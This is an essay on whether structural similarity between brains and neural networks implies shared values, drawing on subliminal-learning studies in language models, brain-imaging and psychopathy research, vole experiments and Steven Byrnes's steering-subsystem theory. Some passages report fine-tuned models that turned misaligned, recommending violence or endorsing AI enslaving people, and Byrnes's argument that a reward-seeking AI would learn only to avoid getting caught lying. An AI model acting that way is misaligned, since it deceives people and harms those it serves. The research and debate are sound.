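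The effect can be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained a Qwen model to acquire a preference for wolves. The model mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers when given the same opening instructions as in training, but in about 13% when given no opening instructions, not far above the 8.9% before training. The effect also depended on the rank of the LoRA correction and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

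Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get the effect while training all the weights. They also showed that a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary. They used small Pythia models with the same architecture and pretraining text, and varied whether the teacher and student had the same initial weights and read the text in the same order. The table shows how often a student came to favour the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and how much its probability of naming that animal typically rose in those cases.

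| What teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every control | Typical rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and order of text | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of text only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

More students in the last group beat every control than would be likely by chance, so the original claim that transfer requires the same or a closely matched model was too strong. But the typical effect was more than 40 times as large when the teacher and student came from exactly the same model. In another model family, OLMo, using the same model again gave the largest effect, but the effects for less closely related pairs followed no clear order.

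The advantage of starting from the same model as the teacher also depends on the training method. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, instead of on the numbers it generated, students from the same model had no consistent advantage. That method gives the student more direct information about the trait, because the training data includes the teacher's probabilities for animal words.

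Abilities can pass between closely related models in a similar way. According to *Beyond Owls* (2026), a model became better at counting letters after training on unrelated answers from a copy of itself that had been trained in that skill. A model from a different family that was trained on the copy's answers scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

Naming an animal is also a poor test of values. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier studies of preferences used teachers that liked the thing in question, so the student might have learned only to think of owls. A teacher that hated owls would help to distinguish liking owls from merely thinking of them. The transfer of misalignment is better evidence that something like a disposition can pass between models, because the students recommended violence in reply to ordinary questions.

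### Compared with a brain

Subliminal learning is the clearest case in which structural similarity predicts a shared disposition, namely to respond alike to training. Two networks can share that disposition without already having the same values. GPT-4o and its misaligned copy are about as closely related as the teachers and students in the subliminal learning experiments, but they give opposite answers about whether AI should enslave people.

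This similarity is also far closer than any between a language model and a brain. We couldn't calculate Δθ_S · Δθ_T for a brain and a transformer, because the brain's synapses don't correspond to the transformer's weights. Two Pythia models with different initial weights have the same architecture, learning rule, objective and pretraining text, none of which a brain shares exactly with a language model. Yet even between those Pythia models, a preference hidden in numbers usually transferred weakly or undetectably.

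This matters for the idea that pretraining distils human minds into language models. A person's kindness presumably subtly influences their choice of words, but a model that learns to predict those words lacks the shared starting point with that person that would let this influence make it kind.

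## People and animals: similar brains with different motives

Two copies of a language model can have nearly the same weights and very different values. People are a rougher example of this. Everyone's brain has the same main regions and signalling chemicals, and presumably learns by the same rules. One of Max H's counterexamples to Millidge's argument compares a supervillain with an average person. Their brains are far more similar to each other than any brain is to any network, yet they have very different motives.

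Real people also differ in how they treat others, and researchers have spent decades looking for matching differences in their brains. If the brain differences were large, Millidge could answer that a villain's brain isn't very similar to other people's.

### What scans reveal about differences between people

Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, analysed three collections of brain scans, from about 50,000 people in total, to find out how closely ordinary differences in behaviour are associated with differences in the brain. Their most detailed analysis covered 3,928 children aged nine and ten. They measured the thickness of each child's cortex at many points, and how closely activity in different regions rose and fell together while the child rested. They then correlated these results with 41 other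 measures, including cognitive ability and symptoms of mental illness.

The median correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.01. The strongest 1% were above 0.06, and the strongest that was replicated in a separate group was 0.16. The square of a correlation is the share of variation it accounts for, so even that correlation accounted for only 2.6% of the differences between children.

Most brain-imaging studies are far too small to detect links like these. The median study has about 25 participants. With so few people, chance alone shifts a correlation by more than 0.5 in about one case in a hundred, so two teams could reach opposite conclusions about the same link. Marek and colleagues calculated that researchers need about 2,200 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06, or about 9,500 if they correct for having searched the whole brain.

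A formula that combines many brain measures does better. The best one in the study predicted scores for acquired knowledge with a correlation of 0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, argued that such formulas can work with far fewer people. Using high-quality scans of young adults, they got replicable predictions for five of six traits with between 75 and 500 participants.

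But one of their traits was age, and the others were cognitive abilities that tend to go together. Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues (2023) replied by running the same code on the larger and more varied group of children. Of 64 pairings of a brain measure with a trait, 31% replicated with 1,000 children, 14% with 500 and none with 75. Both teams accept that fewer people are needed to detect strong links, but they disagree about how common such links are.

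Better methods may reveal stronger links. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, found that scanning people for longer improves predictions. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, found that study design affects the strength of a link. Personality is closer to values than a test score is, but the evidence linking it to the brain is no firmer. *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* (2026) reports trouble reproducing earlier findings about personality and brain connectivity, though it doesn't conclude that the two are unrelated.

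Behaviour could still depend closely on the brain, because scans are coarse and two brains that look almost the same could differ in important ways. This makes it hard to infer a network's motives from its brain score. If scans barely distinguish an anxious child from a calm one, then a network that matches the scans could have the motives of either, or of neither. Marek and colleagues studied abilities and symptoms rather than values, but generosity is unlikely to be easier to see in a scan than intelligence. In their data, mental health questionnaires had weaker links with the brain than cognitive tests did.

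### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is closer to Max H's example. It combines a lack of remorse and a readiness to manipulate people with impulsive, antisocial behaviour. In *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, Radecki, Maurer and colleagues (2026) studied 804 men in American prisons, about 90% of whom reported committing a violent crime. Trained staff interviewed each man, read his file and scored him from 0 to 2 on each of 20 items. The researchers counted a total of 30 or more as high psychopathy and 20 or less as low.

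Men in the high group reported feeling less concern for people in trouble and imagining other people's points of view less often, but the second difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for concern. This resembles the friendly and spiteful systems, which both represented hurt but acted on it differently. A man may understand that a threat will terrify a witness and still feel no reluctance to make it. The evidence comes from questionnaires, though, and prisoners may have reasons to describe themselves as kinder than they are.

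The brain differences were modest. Among men whose data the researchers had not used to fit the formula, the surface area of the cortex accounted for about 8% of the variation in the core traits, such as lack of remorse, and its thickness for about 6%. Neither predicted how much empathy the men reported. Unexpectedly, these men had a larger cortical surface, whereas earlier studies had mostly found less grey matter in people with psychopathy. Nobody has yet reconciled the two findings.

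Those earlier studies were much less consistent than someone who had read only the review articles would have thought. In *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021) examined 38 studies of brain structure in psychopathy, which had tested 791 effects. The studies found no significant difference for 64% of those effects, but such null results made up only 9% of the effects mentioned in 45 review articles.

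A smaller study of 39 psychopathic men and 39 others, *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy* (Pieperhoff, Hofhansel and colleagues, 2025), also found no clear link between brain structure and the core traits. Among the psychopathic men, no association between those traits and the volume of any region survived correction for the number of regions tested. More impulsive and antisocial men did tend to have smaller volumes in several structures beneath the cortex. Radecki and colleagues did not measure those structures, so their larger study can't confirm this.

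Brain activity may differ more consistently than brain structure in psychopathy. *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin's role* (2025) reviews seven fMRI studies of people looking at emotional faces, and six linked psychopathy with a weaker response. But fMRI studies of psychopathic offenders can be very small. Those listed in *The analysis of the prefrontal cortex and its facilitator role of violence* (2026) include groups of 8, 10 and 14.

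The difference in behaviour is therefore much better established than any particular difference in the brain. Researchers haven't found a large brain abnormality that sets callous people apart, so Millidge can't use one to defend his second premise, that the features brains and networks share produce human values in people. Callousness may still depend on a small, localised difference, which a scan of the whole cortex would be badly suited to find.

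### One receptor in one region

Experiments on animals can test whether such small differences matter, because researchers can make the change directly. The best-known example involves voles, which are small rodents. A male prairie vole usually forms a lasting bond with a female after mating and shares a nest with her. Meadow voles are close relatives but don't normally form these bonds.

Vasopressin is a hormone that also carries signals within the brain, where it acts on neurons through receptors. Male prairie voles have many more receptors of one type, V1a, than male meadow voles do in the ventral pallidum, which is part of the brain's reward circuitry. In 2004 Miranda Lim, Larry Young and colleagues used a virus to carry the gene for this receptor into the ventral pallidum of male meadow voles. Each male then spent time with a female and later chose between her and a stranger. The treated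 males were much more likely than untreated ones to prefer their partner.

The extra receptors most likely made the sight and smell of a particular female rewarding. The treatment presumably didn't teach the voles to recognise her, since meadow voles can already tell one another apart. Their dopamine receptors are also distributed much as they are in prairie voles. The treatment would then be like changing one weight in a readout while leaving the representations alone. If we had compared the cortexes of treated and untreated voles, we would probably have found no difference that explained their behaviour.

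The experiment made meadow voles prefer a partner for a few hours in a laboratory, but this is only one part of a pair bond, and it did not make them the same as prairie voles.

Not every receptor involved in bonding can turn it on or off. Oxytocin, a similar hormone, seemed just as important, because drugs that block its receptor had stopped prairie voles from bonding. In 2023 Kristen Berendzen, Devanand Manoli and colleagues used gene editing to breed prairie voles with no working oxytocin receptor from birth. Both males and females still came to prefer their partners, and the females could give birth and nurse their young.

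This doesn't contradict the 2004 result, which concerned a different receptor. Perhaps the voles' brains compensated as they developed, or the earlier drugs had also affected something else. In either case, prairie voles can form the same attachment by more than one route. Together, the experiments suggest that we can't predict how a change to a brain will affect an animal's motives from its size alone. We also need to know where and when the change happened, and what else in the brain can do the same job.

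### A learner and a teacher in one brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has a theory of why some parts of the brain matter so much more for motives than others. According to an article in the magazine Asterisk, he divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem consists mainly of the cortex, the hippocampus, the cerebellum and the striatum, which is part of the basal ganglia. It starts with very little knowledge and learns to model the world and make plans. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, with help from regions such as the pallidum, where Lim and colleagues added receptors. Genes largely fix how the steering subsystem works. It supplies the rewards and other signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns to do.

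On this account, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other mainly because their steering subsystems reward different things, even though their learning subsystems have much the same design. The steering subsystem also processes some sensory input itself. One part of it, the superior colliculus in the midbrain, can detect movement, threats and face-like patterns before the cortex identifies them.

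Byrnes then has to explain how such a simple system could respond to complicated ideas. For example, a scientist who makes a silly mistake in front of a colleague she admires may feel ashamed. Her genes can't contain a description of an admired colleague, so something has to connect that learned concept to an innate reaction. Byrnes proposes circuits called Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. He thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of them, each for a different reaction, such as crying or getting goosebumps.

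A simple learning rule illustrates how one could work. Let each concept i have an activity c_i, which is 1 when the person is thinking of it and 0 otherwise. The assessor predicts the strength of an innate reaction as

ŝ = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

If the reaction that actually occurs is s, each weight then changes:

w_i becomes w_i + η(s − ŝ)c_i

Suppose a baby has an innate warm reaction to smiling faces (s = 1), and his grandmother smiles at him in the kitchen. Both weights start at zero and η is 0.5, so the weights for "grandmother" and "kitchen" each rise to 0.5. The next day he is in the kitchen alone and has no warm reaction (s = 0). The assessor predicted 0.5, so the weight for "kitchen" falls to 0.25. After many days of both kinds, the weight for "grandmother" approaches 1 and the weight for "kitchen" approaches 0. Years later, just thinking of his grandmother can produce the warm reaction,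 although his hypothalamus contains no concept of a grandmother.

This is close to Millidge's own explanation of how a concept becomes rewarding. The main difference is that Byrnes thinks many specific social reactions are innate, whereas Millidge attributes more to language and culture.

Several findings fit Byrnes's theory. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, cited in the Asterisk article, found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution had built many specialised circuits there and a more uniform learning machine in the cortex. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came out closer to the song the bird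 learned from its tutor, so the brain can reward an animal for meeting a learned standard. This feedback is suppressed when the bird sings to a potential mate.

The evidence supports the broad division better than the details. The hypothalamus's variety of cell types could also reflect its other jobs, such as controlling body temperature, and mouse loneliness is very different from human shame. The article, whose author admires the theory, says the details are far from validated and that testing the theory properly might take large new projects to map the brain.

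### A cortex without the drives

If Byrnes is right, engineers could copy everything the cortex does and still leave out most of what makes people care about each other. The resulting system might understand embarrassment well enough to write a novel about it, but never avoid doing something because it would be embarrassing.

Byrnes takes the argument further in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). He is mainly concerned with future "brain-like" artificial superintelligence (ASI) that learns by reinforcement and plans ahead. Such a system looks for the actions that earn the most reward, so a rule against lying tends to teach it only to avoid getting caught. People learn by reinforcement too, but evolution also gave them social instincts. Byrnes expects a system without an equivalent of these instincts to be ruthless by default.

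Byrnes doesn't say the same of today's language models. He thinks they get most of their abilities by imitating people, who mostly aren't ruthless. One commenter objected that developers now use much more reinforcement learning, and that a model that starts by imitating people might keep human-like goals as further training makes it more capable. Byrnes replied that if a system kept making discoveries for the equivalent of centuries, what it had learned from human text would matter less and less, and whatever process selected its new ideas would matter more.

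Neither of them can settle this by argument. The fine-tuning experiments show that a little further training can change a model's values a lot, which partly supports Byrnes. But they also show that the model often moves towards another human character rather than indifference. His argument applies most directly to agents that learn from reward alone, such as AlphaZero, which was rewarded only for winning at a board game.

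### How much of an adult's values is innate?

Byrnes disagreed with both Millidge and Cannell about how much innate drives explain. His disagreement with Millidge, who agreed that status is innately rewarding, was fairly small. Byrnes gave an example that fits Millidge's account. He thought his social drives and circumstances had originally led him to believe in acting with integrity, but by now he wanted to do so at least to some extent for its own sake, even when nobody would find out.

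The disagreement was partly about which kind of AI to prepare for. Millidge expected powerful systems to be built around a language model, so they would already have a rich set of human concepts for reinforcement learning to work on. Byrnes expected that language models would reach a limit and that researchers would then turn to systems that learn continually from reward, as people do. He told Millidge that if he shared Millidge's expectations, he would probably stop studying the hypothalamus.

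The dispute with Cannell went deeper. Cannell, who expected models trained on human text to pick up human goals, thought that drives such as hunger and thirst could not be what mainly trains the brain, because they are soon satisfied. He thought much of the brain learns by seeking "empowerment", which roughly means having more control over what happens next. One way to define it is

E = max I(A; S′)

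where A is the action, S′ is the situation that follows, and I measures how much the choice of action determines the situation. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions. If eight actions reliably lead to eight different situations, E is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the door is locked and all eight actions leave you in the same room, E is zero.

Cannell drew part of his evidence from AI, where agents that seek only a high score do badly at some Atari games and do better when they are also rewarded for exploring. He also pointed out that children play without any obvious benefit and quickly learn the value of money. He saw the desire for status as another case of empowerment, since a person with influential friends can make more things happen.

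Byrnes replied that a general appetite for learning doesn't determine what to learn about, since a curious agent could spend its life studying the arrangement of pebbles on a beach. He thought babies become interested in people because innate circuits draw their attention to things like speech and eye contact. He also cited the Arabian babbler, a bird that competes for status, as a reason to think status drives evolved specifically in social animals. Cannell thought a properly designed drive for empowerment would direct itself towards the world, and doubted that many of the innate detectors still matter much in people.

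Part of the disagreement between Cannell and Byrnes was over the word "values". Cannell meant long-term goals, such as saving the world or getting rich, while Byrnes meant the drives behind those goals. Two people might both want to cure malaria, one out of pity for sick children and the other to win a Nobel prize. They would make many of the same choices, but if someone else offered to finish the job sooner and take the credit, the first would welcome the offer and the second would not.

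The animal evidence favours Byrnes on innate social circuitry. Voles and mice have specific circuits for attachment and company, and it would be surprising if people had none. Empowerment also explains why someone would want powerful friends better than why they would give up an evening for a friend who can do nothing for them. Cannell accepted that empathy needs some innate circuitry, so the two largely agreed on this question.

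However, innate drives leave much of a person's values undetermined. In the online discussion *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?*, one respondent argues that people with identical reward circuits would still develop very different values, because they would have been rewarded for different behaviour. People's reward circuits do differ, the respondent says, but much less than their values do. A child who gets attention for being brave might grow up to want quite different things from a child who gets it for being helpful. If that is right, even an exact copy of the human steering subsystem would not guarantee a decent character. The character of Max H's second supervillain, who shared over 99% of his experiences with an ordinary person, would then depend on the other 1%.

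Some people expect an AI to become kind by thinking hard enough about ethics. Byrnes suggests checking whether their argument would also work for a person with psychopathy, who may understand honour very well without being motivated by it. If it wouldn't, we should be suspicious of it. Thinking about right and wrong may lead most people to behave better only because they already have feelings that make the conclusion matter to them.

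### Split brains

Quintin Pope, one of the originators of shard theory, gave an example that seems to show the reverse, a considerable change in brain architecture without a comparable change in values. The two halves of the cortex communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres that surgeons have sometimes cut to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. Pope pointed out that patients don't end up with alien values after this operation.

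Split-brain patients' values aren't always perfectly unified. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient known as P.S., who could use his right hemisphere to answer questions by spelling out words with letter tiles. When they asked what job he wanted, he said aloud that he wanted to be a draughtsman, but with his right hemisphere he spelled out "automobile race". Both answers were still very human ambitions.

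The example refutes the idea that any large change in wiring produces strange motives. But it fits Byrnes's theory fairly well, because the operation cuts the connection between the two halves of the cortex while leaving the hypothalamus and brainstem in place and connected to both. Most patients had also spent years acquiring their values before the surgery.

In the discussion where Pope raised the split-brain example, another participant replied that any two people differ far less from each other than either differs from a neural network. This is true even of split-brain patients, who have lost a connection between two parts of the brain, whereas a language model has no hypothalamus and never had a childhood in which one could shape what it learned. But Pope had also pointed out that training on human data gives networks some human-like tendencies, so the gap may be smaller than a comparison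 of wiring suggests. The other participant accepted this as a reason for hope, but wanted a more careful argument for it.

### What current networks have instead

The hypothalamus, the brainstem and the reward circuits around them seem to influence motives most directly, along with the connections that attach learned concepts to those motives. The cortex contributes the concepts, and a person's experience helps determine which ones become important. Brain scores for language models come mostly from the cortex, where resemblance is the weakest evidence of what a system wants.

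Artificial networks have something like a steering subsystem during training, because the loss or reward determines what they learn, as innate signals do in an animal. A reward model trained on people's ratings even works a little like a Thought Assessor, because it learns to predict approval from the content of a text. OpenAI's accident with the reversed reward shows what can happen when the reward goes wrong and the rest works normally.

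Developers usually stop using the reward model once training is over, so anything in the finished language model that works like a drive has to be in its weights. A person's steering subsystem, by contrast, keeps working for life. Someone who has talked himself into a cruel plan may still flinch when he sees the victim's face, because part of that reaction doesn't depend on what he has decided to believe. A standard language model has no separate, fixed circuit that could react this way. Its reluctance to hurt people is stored in the same weights as its other habits, and further training can change both at once.

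Developers could try to build such a circuit, but they would need to know what to put in it. Byrnes is working on this problem. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines researchers who already have a powerful brain-like AI asking him what reward function to write, and he doesn't yet have an answer.
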